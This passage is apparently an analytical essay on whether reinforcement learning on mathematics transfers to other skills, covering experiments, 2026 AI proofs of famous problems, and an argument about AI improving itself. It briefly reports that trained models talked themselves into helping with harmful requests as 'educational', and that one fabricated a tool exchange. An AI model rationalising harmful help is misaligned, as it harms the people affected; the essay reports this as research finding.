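| Countdown with full thinking | 41.7 | 43.8 | 53.0 | 61.3 |

Training on Countdown, a game with no science in it, raised the model's science score by nine points, more than training on the summaries of real mathematics did. The model probably transferred a way of working, in which it tries something, checks it, and goes back if it fails. This is some of the best evidence for claim C, because training on a narrow game improved performance in fields that have little obvious overlap with it.

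But a model can learn to work like this only once. The original model had never been trained to reason at length, so it had a lot to gain. Similarly, someone who learns to check their work will do better in every exam, but a second year of learning to check it will help much less. The training also made the models more likely to help with harmful requests. Sometimes they reasoned their way into helping, for example by concluding that the request was "for educational purposes".

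### Models that already reason at length

Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) got much less encouraging results in *Breaking Barriers*. They tested 18 models on 16 benchmarks, before and after reinforcement learning. The benchmarks covered mathematics, programming and what they call knowledge-intensive reasoning, which includes law, finance and medicine. On average, accuracy rose by 2.87 percentage points in the domains a model had been trained on and fell by 3.19 points in the others.

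Individual models varied widely around these averages. Eight of the 18 got worse in the domain they were trained in, and six improved outside it. The median change was a rise of about 1.7 points in-domain and a fall of about 2.5 points out-of-domain. One method of training on code raised a 7-billion-parameter model's in-domain accuracy by 30 points and lowered its out-of-domain accuracy by 23. The same method raised both by about 25 points in a model twice the size.

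Some of these changes may have little to do with reasoning. One finance model fell from 3.26% to 1.28% on PubMedQA, a set of medical questions answered yes, no or maybe. Random guessing would score about 33%, so neither version can have been answering properly.

The developers of the 18 models had used different data and methods, so Hu and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They trained three copies of a model with 1.5 billion parameters, each on 40,000 problems from a different domain (mathematics, programming or knowledge-intensive reasoning). Training on mathematics improved programming as well as mathematics, but training on either one made the model worse at knowledge-intensive questions. None of the three copies improved significantly across the domains it hadn't trained in.

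Training on knowledge-intensive questions improved the model's mathematics but lowered its scores on knowledge-intensive tests. Hu and colleagues suggest that unstructured reasoning contains the elements of structured reasoning, so skill transfers from law to mathematics but not from mathematics to law. That conclusion seems strange, because the training failed in its own domain. A simpler explanation is that a very small model doesn't know much law or medicine, and rewarding it for correct answers is a poor way to teach it facts.

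The disagreement with Huan and colleagues is smaller than it looks, because the two studies began with different kinds of model. Huan and colleagues used a model fresh from pretraining. The small model in the controlled experiment and seven of the 18 models in the survey had already learned from the worked solutions of DeepSeek-R1, a strong reasoning model. If the habit of reasoning at length is the main thing that transfers, these models already had it. Hu and colleagues' results fit this explanation fairly well. When they repeated the mathematics training on a Llama model that had not learned from such solutions, its out-of-domain accuracy rose by 1.41 points. They emphasise that in-domain gains exceeded out-of-domain gains by about five points with or without that preparation, but claim C depends on whether the out-of-domain change is positive.

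If training raised a shared capacity, more training should also bring larger gains in other domains. Hu and colleagues found that the gap widened during training and then levelled off. *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026) gives a clearer example, from models that act in simulated environments. Doubling the training on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes around a warehouse, nearly doubled the gain in Sokoban, from 35.7 to 68.4 points. Success rates rose from 34.0% to 36.9% in an online shop, but fell from 20.0% to 17.5% on household tasks and from 13.0% to 9.7% on simple science experiments.

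### Familiar and unfamiliar domains

Whether training improves a model's performance may depend on the domain being tested as well as the one it trained in. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) trained a separate copy of a pretrained Qwen model for each of six domains, using 3,000 problems per domain. The pattern of results was very similar for the 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter models.

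The model improved at mathematics, programming and science after training in other domains. It improved little at solving logic puzzles, predicting what a program will do, or answering questions about tables unless it trained on those tasks. Within mathematics and programming, training in other domains helped more on the easier tests than on the harder ones.

Cheng, Hao and colleagues suggest that the difference lies in pretraining. The Qwen models' pretraining included a great deal of mathematics, code and science, so almost any reinforcement learning could bring out knowledge they already had. It included fewer logic grids, so the models had to learn those from practice. This is a guess, because the researchers didn't measure how much of each domain was in the pretraining text, but other evidence supports it. *OMEGA* (Dziri, 2025) cites an experiment in which Qwen models improved by more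 than 10 points in mathematics even when the rewards were random or wrong. So a Qwen model that improves at mathematics after training on science questions may not have learned any mathematics from them.

Training in one domain can produce a narrow skill. Open-Reasoner-Zero, a 32-billion-parameter model that other researchers had trained mostly on mathematics, scored 47.5% on competition mathematics, while a model of the same size that Cheng, Hao and colleagues had trained on all six domains scored 34.9%. On zebra puzzles, in which the player works out from clues who lives in which house, the mathematical model scored 0.5% and the six-domain model 45.2%. The mathematical model's failure is striking because most people would expect someone who is good at competition mathematics to manage a zebra puzzle, though practice with the required form of answer probably accounts for some of the difference.

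When trained mostly on difficult mathematics problems instead of the full range, the 7-billion-parameter model scored higher on competition mathematics (21.7% versus 15.8%) but lower on an easy programming test (73.1% versus 82.3%). A developer who focuses on advanced mathematics may therefore be choosing data that transfers less well.

### The same data, opposite results

Cheng, Huang and colleagues trained two models on 48,000 mathematics problems from Huan and colleagues' collection. One was again Qwen3-14B-Base, and the other was Gemma-3-12B-IT, a Google model already trained to follow instructions.

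| Test | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2024) | 14.3 | 33.1 | 25.9 | 28.4 |
| Competitive programming (CodeContests) | 21.0 | 23.6 | 24.4 | 21.0 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 42.4 | 47.3 | 38.1 | 35.9 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
| Common sense about time (MC-TACO) | 50.0 | 63.5 | 76.5 | 68.1 |
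| Using software tools (ToolUse) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 66.2 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 68.1 |
| Questions about a passage (CoQA) | 11.8 | 53.6 | 52.3 | 78.6 |

On eight of the 14 tests outside mathematics, one model improved and the other got worse. Training on mathematics helped Qwen with planning, but predicting the same for Gemma would have been wrong.

Neither model gained much overall, although both scored much higher on CoQA. This may be because CoQA's marking compares the words in an answer with those in a reference answer, which penalises wordy replies. On the other 13 tests, Qwen's scores rose by an average of 0.5 points and Gemma's fell by 1.1. In mathematics, Qwen gained 12 points on average and Gemma only two. Gemma improved so little in mathematics that it was unlikely to show much transfer, and some of its smaller changes could be chance. The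 two models also differed in their earlier training, which may explain some of the difference in their results.

The results for Qwen also weaken the findings of Huan and colleagues, who had used the same starting model and nearly the same problems. In their experiment, reinforcement learning slightly improved the model's ability to follow instructions and spot false answers. Cheng, Huang and colleagues found that scores on both tests fell by more than six points.

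After training, the model failed some questions it still had the ability to answer. One task was to make a single request to a software tool that looks up facts about axolotls. The original Qwen model correctly made the request and stopped. After training, it made the same request, but then asked for the tool's output, made up a further exchange, and repeated the request several times. Continuing to work at length is useful in mathematics, but here it made a correct answer wrong.

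### Reweighting strategies the model already has

Cheng, Huang and colleagues explain both the gains and the losses with a theory in which a model first picks a strategy for a problem, such as searching through every case or simplifying the algebra, and then carries it out. Training on mathematics makes the model more likely to pick the strategies that work in mathematics. The more another problem looks to the model like the ones it trained on, the more this change affects it. Whether the change helps depends on which strategies that problem needs.

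Suppose that the model always succeeds if it picks a strategy that works. After very long training, its chance of success on a new task is

$$P_{\text{after}} = \frac{P_0(S \cap V)}{P_0(S)}$$

where $V$ is the set of strategies that work on the new task, $S$ is the set that training favours most on problems of that kind, and $P_0$ is the probability that the original model picks a strategy from a given set. In other words, the model drops every strategy outside $S$ and keeps its old preferences among the rest.

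Suppose the original model chooses among three strategies with probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and training restricts it to the last two, so $P_0(S)$ is 0.5. On a task that only the second strategy can solve, the chance of success rises from 0.3 to 0.3/0.5, or 0.6. On a task that only the first can solve, it falls from 0.5 to zero. Both changes occur even though the model has learned nothing new.

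For shorter training, a second formula gives the probability of each strategy $z$ on the new task. With a single training problem, it is

$$p_t(z) \propto p_0(z)\left[\frac{q_t(z)}{q_0(z)}\right]^{c}$$

Here $p_0$ and $p_t$ are the probabilities on the new task before and after training, $q_0$ and $q_t$ are the probabilities on the training problem, and $c$ is how much the two problems overlap in the model's representation of them. Suppose that both problems start with the same probabilities, and that training has so far cut the first strategy from 0.5 to 0.1 on the training problem:

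| Strategy | Before training | New task, overlap of ½ | New task, overlap of 1 | Very long training, any positive overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Second | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Third | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.40 |

With no overlap, nothing changes.

The theory also explains why supervised fine-tuning can harm performance in other domains more than reinforcement learning does. Reinforcement learning strengthens every strategy that leads to a correct answer, while supervised fine-tuning strengthens only the strategies in the examples. Cheng, Huang and colleagues fine-tuned both models on the same examples, which a larger Qwen model had written. Gemma got worse on all 14 tests outside mathematics, and Qwen got worse on ten. The researchers suggest that Qwen did better because the larger Qwen model's strategies were closer to those the smaller one already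 tended to use.

To look for reweighting in practice, the researchers collected 16 responses from Qwen to each of 240 questions, both before and after its mathematics training. They used another language model to sort the responses by the route each took to the answer. The average number of different routes per question fell from 3.24 to 2.66. On one programming question, the original model used three routes, and half the responses used an efficient search through a sorted list. After training, all 16 responses used that search.

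However, 12.7% of the trained model's responses took a route that never appeared among the original model's 16 attempts at the same question. On another programming question, the original model always compared every pair of positions, while 11 of the trained model's responses used a faster search. Training may have created new strategies, but 16 attempts are too few to tell. A route that the original model used 5% of the time would still have a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 attempts.

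Training brought both gains and losses when models had many attempts at each problem. The researchers let each model try some problems 1,024 times and counted a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. Mathematics training doubled Qwen's success rate per attempt on the 2024 competition problems, but the share it solved at least once fell from 90% to 83%. The drop amounts to only two problems out of 30, and the original model had solved each of those in no more than three of its 1,024 attempts. On puzzles about moving coloured boxes to their targets, the share solved at least once rose from 34% to 51%.

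Results on individual problems changed far more. There was one box puzzle that Gemma never solved in 1,024 attempts before its mathematics training, but solved 749 times afterwards. The original Qwen model solved one programming problem 375 times, but a copy trained on both mathematics and programming never solved it, because every program it wrote was too slow. Reweighting could explain both cases if the original Gemma model had a very small chance of success. The theory can't rule out other changes, though, because a fixed set of strategies is one of its assumptions.

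Dziri's experiments with small models suggest that new strategies are hard to learn in short training. Reinforcement learning on 1,000 problems improved scores by 38 points on the same kinds of problem and by 19 on somewhat harder versions. It helped much less when a problem combined two skills that the model had practised separately, such as finding a greatest common divisor and then using it to solve a polynomial. On problems that needed an unfamiliar approach, the success rate stayed near zero. AI has since produced original mathematics, so this limit isn't permanent, but the results show that a single narrow course of training may change little.

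If reweighting explains most of the transfer, the ensemble hypothesis can account for it without any shared capacity. The strategies would be a modern version of Thorndike and Woodworth's identical elements, which help wherever two tasks share them. A defender of the core hypothesis could reasonably reply that some strategies, such as checking an answer before giving it, are useful almost everywhere and might make up the core. But training could then improve the core only up to a limit, because reweighting can't help a model that already picks the best strategy it has every time.

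### Whether more varied training transfers further

The models in these experiments had between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters, and most of the training was short. Cheng, Huang and colleagues, for example, ran 200 steps of reinforcement learning for their main comparison. Leading developers train much larger models for much longer, and in more than one domain. *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes training on tens of thousands of simulated environments in more than 20 domains at once. Developers do this partly to avoid damaging a model's other skills. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), from another developer, reports that training on mathematics alone commonly weakens instruction-following or programming.

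It isn't clear whether larger models transfer more. After training on the same worked solutions, Ren and colleagues' 14-billion-parameter model gained 17.6 points in programming, while their 8-billion-parameter version gained 1.9. Hu and colleagues found that in-domain gains grew faster with size than out-of-domain gains. The results may differ because Hu and colleagues compared models that had already learned to reason or follow instructions, while Ren and colleagues' models had not.

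There is better evidence that variety helps. For *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) built 400 small environments, each generating endless problems of one kind, such as sorting numbers, solving sudoku or integrating a function. The problems in an environment get harder once the model gets 90% of the current ones right. The researchers set 50 environments aside and trained models in increasing numbers of the others. The more environments a model trained in, the better it did in the 50 it had never seen.

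They then used all 400 to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had stopped improving after more than 20,000 hours of computing on its original problems. Its average score on six benchmarks in mathematics, programming and logic rose by 3.37 points. Continuing the original training instead added only 0.49 points and used more than three times as much computing.

Other experiments mostly agree:

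- *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) compares 25,000 real programming problems with 20,000 artificial ones from four kinds of environment. The artificial problems led to better results in mathematics, which neither set covered.
- *EnvFactory* (2026) reports that models got better at using unfamiliar software tools as the number of training environments rose from 50 to 85, though the later additions helped less.
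- *CUA-Gym* (2026) keeps the amount of data fixed at 3,000 examples of computer use and spreads them over either 10 or 80 environments. The wider spread brought a modest gain. This experiment used imitation rather than reinforcement learning.
- *Selecting Diverse SFT Traces Improves Post-RL Generalization* (2026) varies the solutions instead of the problems. Models that first imitated many different routes to an answer went on to solve more problems after reinforcement learning, including kinds that were absent from the imitation stage.

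We would expect the last result under the reweighting theory, since reinforcement learning can select from more strategies in a model that starts with more. Adding 5,000 programming problems to the 48,000 in mathematics also helped Cheng, Huang and colleagues' Qwen model in both domains. It scored 46.2% on the 2024 competition problems, compared with 33.1% after training on mathematics alone. But its scores for following instructions and using tools fell slightly further.

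Mixing domains in training can also hurt performance. *Block-R1* (2026) deals with diffusion language models, which fill in blocks of text instead of writing one word after another. Training on several domains together with the same block size gave much worse results than training on one. Choosing a suitable block size for each example recovered most of the lost performance, so the problem seems to have been a technical conflict between the domains, not a shortage of capacity.

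Both hypotheses predict that variety in training will help. On the core hypothesis, a model trained to do many different things develops machinery that works for all of them, as Yudkowsky and Soares expect. On the ensemble hypothesis, a model trained on 350 kinds of puzzle is more likely to have been trained on something close to the next one. Nearly all of these experiments tested the models on puzzles, mathematics, programming or software, the same sorts of task they were trained on. To tell the hypotheses apart, researchers would need to increase the variety of puzzles and check whether a model also gets steadily better at something remote, such as contract law or advising a manager.

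They would also need to measure how quickly the model learns, as with the chess players who take up Go. *Connect the Dots* (2026) begins to address this by training models on sequences of related tasks, where what a model learns in earlier tasks can help it in later ones. In what the paper calls preliminary results, the trained models earned higher rewards late in a sequence and also improved in domains that were absent from their training. But this training rewards a model for learning as it goes, unlike training on separate mathematics problems, which rewards only correct answers.

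## Superhuman mathematics and performance in other work

In autumn 2021, Richard Ngo and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed about whether an AI without general intelligence could be good at science. OpenAI's GPT-3, then one of the best-known language models, wrote fluent paragraphs on almost any subject, but many of them were nonsense.

In his exchange with Yudkowsky, Ngo argued that before anyone builds an AI with general intelligence, someone will build one that does scientific research better than a "village idiot", meaning a person at about the tenth percentile of human intelligence. If the core of general intelligence is what separates humans from chimpanzees, such people have it, and their brains are very similar to Einstein's. Ngo therefore thought it would be surprising if an AI without the core surpassed them but never matched the best scientists, because its progress would have to stop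 within a very narrow range of ability. His argument implies that an AI could become superhuman at science without much general intelligence.

Yudkowsky doubted that such an AI would beat even the village idiot. He didn't think a mind with a chimpanzee's general intelligence and a speciality in science would normally come about. He granted that the gap between ordinary people and Einstein was a little wider than he used to think, because Go programs had taken a couple of years to get from professional level to beating everyone. But he thought it would be "quite weird" if AIs could hold humanlike conversations and run their own companies for a long time without being much good at science.

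Ngo and Yudkowsky tried to find a test to compare GPT-3 with people. Ngo suggested giving people an economics textbook for a month, then asking them and GPT-3 the same questions about inflation and prices. Yudkowsky objected that GPT-3 hadn't learned from a textbook. He thought it would be fairer to have people read a thousand Reddit arguments about inflation and learn to write convincing new ones. He wouldn't be impressed even by a model that could argue as well as an economics professor if it had read its arguments on the internet. He wanted to know whether it could make good points that no professor had ever made, or invent a handaxe when nobody had seen one. Ngo replied that this was a very high standard, which most economics professors may not have met either.

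AI has now made real discoveries in mathematics. If Yudkowsky was right, a system that can do this probably has general intelligence, so we should expect it to be good at most other things too. On Ngo's view, it could make such discoveries without being good at much else.

### Which systems solved the problems

The Jacobian conjecture is about maps built from polynomials, such as the one that sends $(x, y)$ to $(x + y^2, y)$. The Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches areas near each point. For this map it is 1 everywhere, and another polynomial map, which sends $(x, y)$ to $(x - y^2, y)$, undoes the first. The conjecture was that if a polynomial map's determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, some polynomial map undoes it. In July 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, disproved it with Claude Fable 5. Smithsonian magazine's *A.I. Disproves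 a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that the model worked on the problem during the football World Cup final, and that the mathematician Akhil Mathew had suggested it.

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread. It is equivalent to a limit on the error of a standard estimate:

$$\left|\pi(x) - \mathrm{li}(x)\right| < \frac{\sqrt{x}\,\ln x}{8\pi} \qquad \text{for every } x \geq 2657$$

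Here $\pi(x)$ is the number of primes up to $x$, and $\mathrm{li}(x)$ estimates it by adding up $1/\ln t$, the approximate density of primes near each number $t$. There are 78,498 primes below a million, and the estimate is about 78,628. The Riemann hypothesis implies that the error at a million is less than 550, and it implies a similar bound for numbers far too large to check.

On 20 November 2026, Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann Hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies that it is correct. Volunteers used two tools to confirm that the code proves the right statement, and several independent programs checked the argument itself.

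Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's account of who did what. Alpöge had a plan for combining two ideas that worked in a simplified setting, and he found the right place to try it on the real problem. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me". The proof builds on an older argument about a simpler relative of the hypothesis. That argument relies on counting some solutions more than once, which is hard to imitate with whole numbers. The new proof imitates this repeated counting with a chain of operations called theta lifts, and Claude proposed using $\sqrt{X}$ links for a sum over the numbers up to $X$. Alpöge expected this to make other mathematicians "fall out of their chairs". He describes the idea as new, so it seems to meet Yudkowsky's demand for something nobody had said before.

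The invariant subspace problem concerns rules that turn one infinite list of numbers into another. One rule moves every number a place to the right and puts a zero at the front. Applying it to a list that begins with zero gives another list that begins with zero, so these lists form a smaller space that the rule never leads out of, called an invariant subspace. Mathematicians had wondered for decades whether every rule of a certain well-behaved kind has one. In December 2026, Anthropic released a counterexample, a rule that has none. According to *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026), Go Check Yourself rebuilt the accompanying Lean proof from scratch and ran it through three separate checkers, which all accepted it. Anthropic's researchers had read and confirmed the argument and improved its presentation.

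These results matter more to the core hypothesis if they came from general-purpose models than if they came from a system like AlphaZero, which could only play games.

| Problem | Result | System credited |
|---|---|---|
| Jacobian conjecture | Disproved, July 2026 | Claude Fable 5, a publicly available model |
| Navier–Stokes equations for fluids | Solved, September 2026 | An internal OpenAI model |
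| Riemann hypothesis | Proved, November 2026 | "Claude", working with Alpöge |
| Invariant subspace problem | Counterexample, December 2026 | An internal Claude research model |

The Jacobian result clearly came from a general-purpose model. It is less clear whether the others did. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* attributes the Navier–Stokes result only to an internal model, and in the passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Alpöge doesn't name a version of Claude. In August, Anthropic had credited "an unreleased research version of Claude" with a partial result on the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis is usually stated as a claim that certain points all lie on one line, and the model raised the share proven to lie there from 41.6% to 67.2%. A "research version" could be an ordinary model awaiting release, or one with much more training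 on proofs. Anthropic's *How Claude is uplifting biomolecular modeling* (2026) mentions "an internal, general-purpose research model" that sped up biology software, but this may not be the model that produced the proofs.

Other evidence suggests that general-purpose models can do mathematics at this level. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level problems, and had helped solve long-standing open problems. The same model browses the web, writes software and does office work. The programmer Simon Willison says that Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, worked for almost a year on problems related to Navier–Stokes with Claude and OpenAI's programming tool Codex, mainly using GPT-5.6 Sol.

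More specialised systems have achieved less. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes a project with AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model writes programs, software scores them, and the model tries to improve on the best. Of 67 problems, it slightly improved on the best known solution for 23, matched it for 36 and fell short for eight. One of the mathematicians involved thought an expert might have got any one of these results in a few months.

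So a system can be superhuman at mathematics and still do other work. But the term "general-purpose" refers to what people can use a model for, not to how its developers divided up its training. A model that writes emails and proves theorems may still have learned to prove theorems mostly through practice with proofs.

### The same generation of models at other work

OSWorld 2.0 tests a model's ability to use a computer. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% in about 40 minutes per task, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% in about 75. Astra solved 98% of the hardest FrontierMath problems but failed more than a quarter of these tasks. The two percentages aren't directly comparable, because a test designer can make either kind of task as hard as they like, but few people would find research mathematics easier than using a computer. Astra also took only about half as long as Sol, so models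 are improving quickly at computer use.

In *Yes, Claude can do Nine Loops* (von Hippel, 2026), the science writer Matt von Hippel describes challenging AI companies to do a calculation in a simplified theory of particle physics. Researchers knew in principle how to do the calculation, but it was too large for them to carry out. He chose a calculation rather than a problem that needed a new idea because nobody knows how hard a new idea is to find until someone finds it. Claude did the calculation within about a month.

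Matthew Schwartz let Claude look for problems that suited it. *Claude-shaped science* (Schwartz, 2026) describes how this led to a toolkit for exact calculations, which Claude then connected to ecology, population genetics and a dozen other fields. Many of the connections were correct but at first of little scientific interest, so Schwartz had to work with experts in each field to steer the project towards questions they cared about.

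Von Hippel had already chosen a precise question, while Schwartz's project depended on finding good ones. The famous mathematical problems resemble von Hippel's challenge because mathematicians had stated each one exactly and agreed that it was worth solving long before an AI tried it.

### The 2021 predictions now

In mathematics, AI went very quickly from moderate success to solving the hardest problems. According to Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, a language model first solved a somewhat famous problem exactly six months before the Riemann proof. Few people expected progress this fast. Mowshowitz reports that as recently as July, forecasts on the forecasting site Metaculus put a proof in the 2040s, and Williams notes that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050 for a proof made with AI's help.

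This supports Ngo's claim that an AI was unlikely to get stuck between ordinary people and Einstein. But Yudkowsky also thought the gap was narrow, so it doesn't show which of them was right. Models may still be between those two levels in work that includes choosing the question, since Schwartz needed experts to steer Claude's project towards worthwhile questions.

Whether Yudkowsky's prediction has failed depends on whether the models have general intelligence. If they don't, he was wrong to expect such systems to remain below ordinary people at science, at least if mathematics counts as science. If they do, his prediction hasn't failed, but he has to explain why a model that helps to solve long-open problems still fails many tasks that involve using a computer. He had thought it would be weird to have AIs that could run companies but weren't much good at science, and the current situation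 is closer to the reverse.

Ngo's position isn't confirmed either. He was imagining AI without much general intelligence, but these models know something about nearly every subject and can work out the rules of unfamiliar games. Confirming his position would require a measure of their general intelligence that doesn't rely on the successes in dispute.

### Ability need not follow the human pattern

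AI's uneven abilities look odd mainly because we compare them with people's. Someone who could prove the Riemann hypothesis could also fill in an online form. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026) argues that we have no reason to expect the same of AI. It calls the human pattern of strengths and weaknesses "familiar intelligence" and argues that AI is likely to be "strange intelligence". Strange intelligence combines superhuman ability in some fields with subhuman ability in others, and can make surprising errors even where it excels.

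They define general intelligence much as Legg and Hutter do, in terms of goals and environments. Reducing it to one number requires deciding how much each goal and environment should count, and they argue that any such decision is arbitrary. Suppose a model scores 95 in mathematics and 50 in office work, and a person scores 40 and 80. With equal weights, the model leads 72.5 to 60. If office work counts three times as much as mathematics, the person leads 70 to about 61.

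Like Goldfeder and colleagues, Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that people are good at only some tasks. Humans can't work out a hundred digits of pi in their heads, but we don't usually conclude from this that they lack general intelligence.

The argument about weights is right, but it matters less when we compare AI models with each other. If a new model beats an old one in both mathematics and office work, it scores higher overall whatever the weights. This is roughly what has happened from one generation to the next, which is partly why benchmark scores correlate so strongly.

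Chilson and Schwitzgebel also conclude that general intelligence isn't a unified capacity, but this doesn't follow from the lack of a natural scale. There is no natural way to combine a car's top speed and the weight it can tow into a single score, but a more powerful engine can improve both. Similarly, a shared capacity could contribute to every domain and still leave performance very uneven across them, if domains depend on it to different degrees or need different amounts of specific skill.

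Their practical advice is sound even if a core exists. A silly mistake doesn't show that a system lacks great general ability, and excellent results on one type of task don't justify assumptions about other types. They give IQ tests as an example. Current language models score above the human average, but those scores may not predict the same things about a model as they do about a person.

### Why mathematics is ahead

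Weak transfer must be part of the reason models improved faster at mathematics than at other work. If training on proofs improved everything else equally, office work would have improved just as fast, even though mathematics is easy to check and developers put a lot of effort into it. Experiments on smaller models support this, since reinforcement learning on mathematics usually brought much smaller gains elsewhere, and sometimes losses. However, weak transfer doesn't explain why mathematics pulled ahead rather than another subject, such as bookkeeping.

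Easy checking does help to explain it. A program that recognises correct answers can reward a model for them during training, and it also lets the model use many attempts at a hard problem. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of $n$ attempts succeeds is

$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

If a model has a 1% chance of being correct on each attempt, 500 attempts give a 99.3% chance of at least one correct answer, which the checker will find. Without a checker, a model that can't tell its correct answers from its wrong ones still has only a 1% chance of submitting a correct one.

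Checking matters even more in long arguments, where one wrong step can ruin the whole. A checker that catches each mistake as it happens lets the model fix it and carry on. Without such a checker, a model seems very unlikely to produce a correct proof of 17 million lines.

Schwartz's project fits this explanation. The connections Claude found were often correct but unremarkable, and software can check whether a calculation is right much more easily than whether anyone will care about the answer.

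Within mathematics, too, the models seem strongest at the part that software can check. Lean can check that every step of a proof follows, but not that a reader will understand it. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, reports that Alpöge released only code because written versions of the proof ran to more than 250,000 pages. Torres also describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, which shows that the Lean proof accompanying OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result doesn't correspond to the written one. But some of the Riemann proof's length may reflect how hard the problem is, and Alpöge expects that people will be able to shorten the proof enormously.

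Models should also do well outside mathematics when their work is easy to check, and in some cases they do. In just under four weeks, the internal model that Anthropic described in September made more than 30 programs for modelling proteins and other biological molecules run about four times as fast, on average. This work was easy to check because anyone can time a program and compare its output with the original's.

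Yudkowsky reacted similarly to the Riemann proof. In a post that Mowshowitz quotes, he wrote that the methods behind it should generalise to "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test". This is a claim about how developers can train models, and it would be true even if practice with proofs did not improve a model's other abilities. It is therefore compatible with the ensemble hypothesis, which Yudkowsky rejects.

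But ease of checking can't be the whole explanation, because computer use is often checkable too. The original OSWorld benchmark, for example, used scripts to test whether a model had completed each task. Practice may be harder to provide for computer use, because developers have to supply working copies of the software and each attempt can be slow.

The effect of training effort is harder to isolate, because developers have good reason to focus on tasks where answers are easy to check. But they also have strong commercial reasons to make models better at office work, and they already pay large sums for training material from particular industries. If effort alone decided which abilities came first, we might expect models to be at least as good at office work as at mathematics. Effort seems to better explain differences between companies. For example, Anthropic had concentrated on programming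 and on tasks where a model acts on its own, which may be why its 2024 and 2025 models were relatively weak at advanced mathematics.

How much effort people put into using the models could also matter. Williams suggests that AI may be able to solve the hardest mathematical problems but struggle to plan a wedding. Alpöge, an expert mathematician, spent months guiding Claude towards the Riemann proof, and few people have put that much work into planning a wedding with a model. However, expert guidance can't explain most of mathematics' lead. OpenAI released hundreds of new mathematical results in October 2026, and Torres notes that most of them came from a single prompt.

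## Whether these skills extend to improving AI

If skill in mathematics and programming extended to AI research, AI systems could help build better AI, which could then help build still better AI. This skill seems more likely to extend to AI research than to contract law, because AI researchers spend much of their time writing programs. But they also do other work, some of which software can't check.

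### The parts of AI research

Suppose a team suspects a model would learn faster if it saw the easiest parts of its training text first. The team has to decide that the idea is worth testing, write code to sort the text, train models with and without the sorting, and work out what the difference in scores means. It also needs enough computing power, or compute.

| Part of the work | In this example | Can software check it? |
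|---|---|---|
| Writing code | Sorting the text and feeding it to the model | Mostly. Tests show whether the program works and how fast it runs, but not whether colleagues will be able to maintain it |
| Designing and running experiments | Choosing the size of the models and what to keep the same | Partly. Software can tell whether a run finished, but not whether it answers the question |
| Interpreting results | Deciding whether the sorting caused a two-point gain | Partly. Software can calculate how likely the gain is by chance, but can't rule out every other explanation |
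| Choosing problems | Preferring this idea to fifty others | No, or only months later |
| Obtaining compute | Getting chips, electricity and money | There is no answer to check. Success depends on factories, power stations and investors |

Research judgement is the ability to choose worthwhile problems and experiments and to see which results matter. Researchers often call it research taste.

AI research is in one respect easier to check than research in most fields, because a new training method eventually produces a model that people can test. But this check is slow and expensive. If a full training run takes three months, a team can do only four a year, one after another, while a proof checker can mark thousands of attempts in a day. So researchers try their ideas on small models and use judgement to guess which will still work on large ones.

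AI seems to help most with the parts of AI development that are easy to check. In April 2026, Anthropic described the speed-up its work got from Claude Mythos Preview as "concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment" (quoted in Kwa, 2026). Newer models are still weak at research judgment. When Epoch AI gave six of them tasks from its own research in November, they tended to reuse existing ideas and had trouble picking out the key findings.

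### An argument in three premises

The argument that AI will soon take over its own improvement has three premises:

1. AI is superhuman at the parts of AI research that software can check.
2. Ability at the other parts will follow.
3. Nothing left over will hold the process back.

If all three are true, each generation of AI will help to build the next one faster. This is usually called recursive self-improvement, though Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reserves the term for an AI that can design and develop its own successor without human help, and states that the company has not yet built one. Others use the term for any AI help with building later models.

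Premise 1 is true of proofs and of programming problems with clear tests, but less true of everyday engineering. At Google DeepMind, people still had to guide or contribute to about 88% of code changes in autumn 2026, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

Premise 2 could come true through transfer, since practice with proofs and programs might improve a model's research judgement. This requires claim C, that training in a few domains raises a shared capacity. The experiments on smaller models aren't encouraging, because training in one domain often brought little or no gain in distant ones. Mathematics and research judgement do overlap somewhat, since a mathematician has to choose which approach to try next. Claude chose well when it proposed a new construction for the Riemann proof, but it was choosing a method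 for a problem that people had already picked.

Developers could also train models on research directly. They could give a model a small training run to improve, let it try changes, and reward it for any improvement. They also have records of past experiments, so they could ask a model which of two ideas worked better and compare its answer with the record. Neither method depends on far transfer, since the model practises the skill it needs. The main risk is that the model would learn what works in small experiments but not in large ones.

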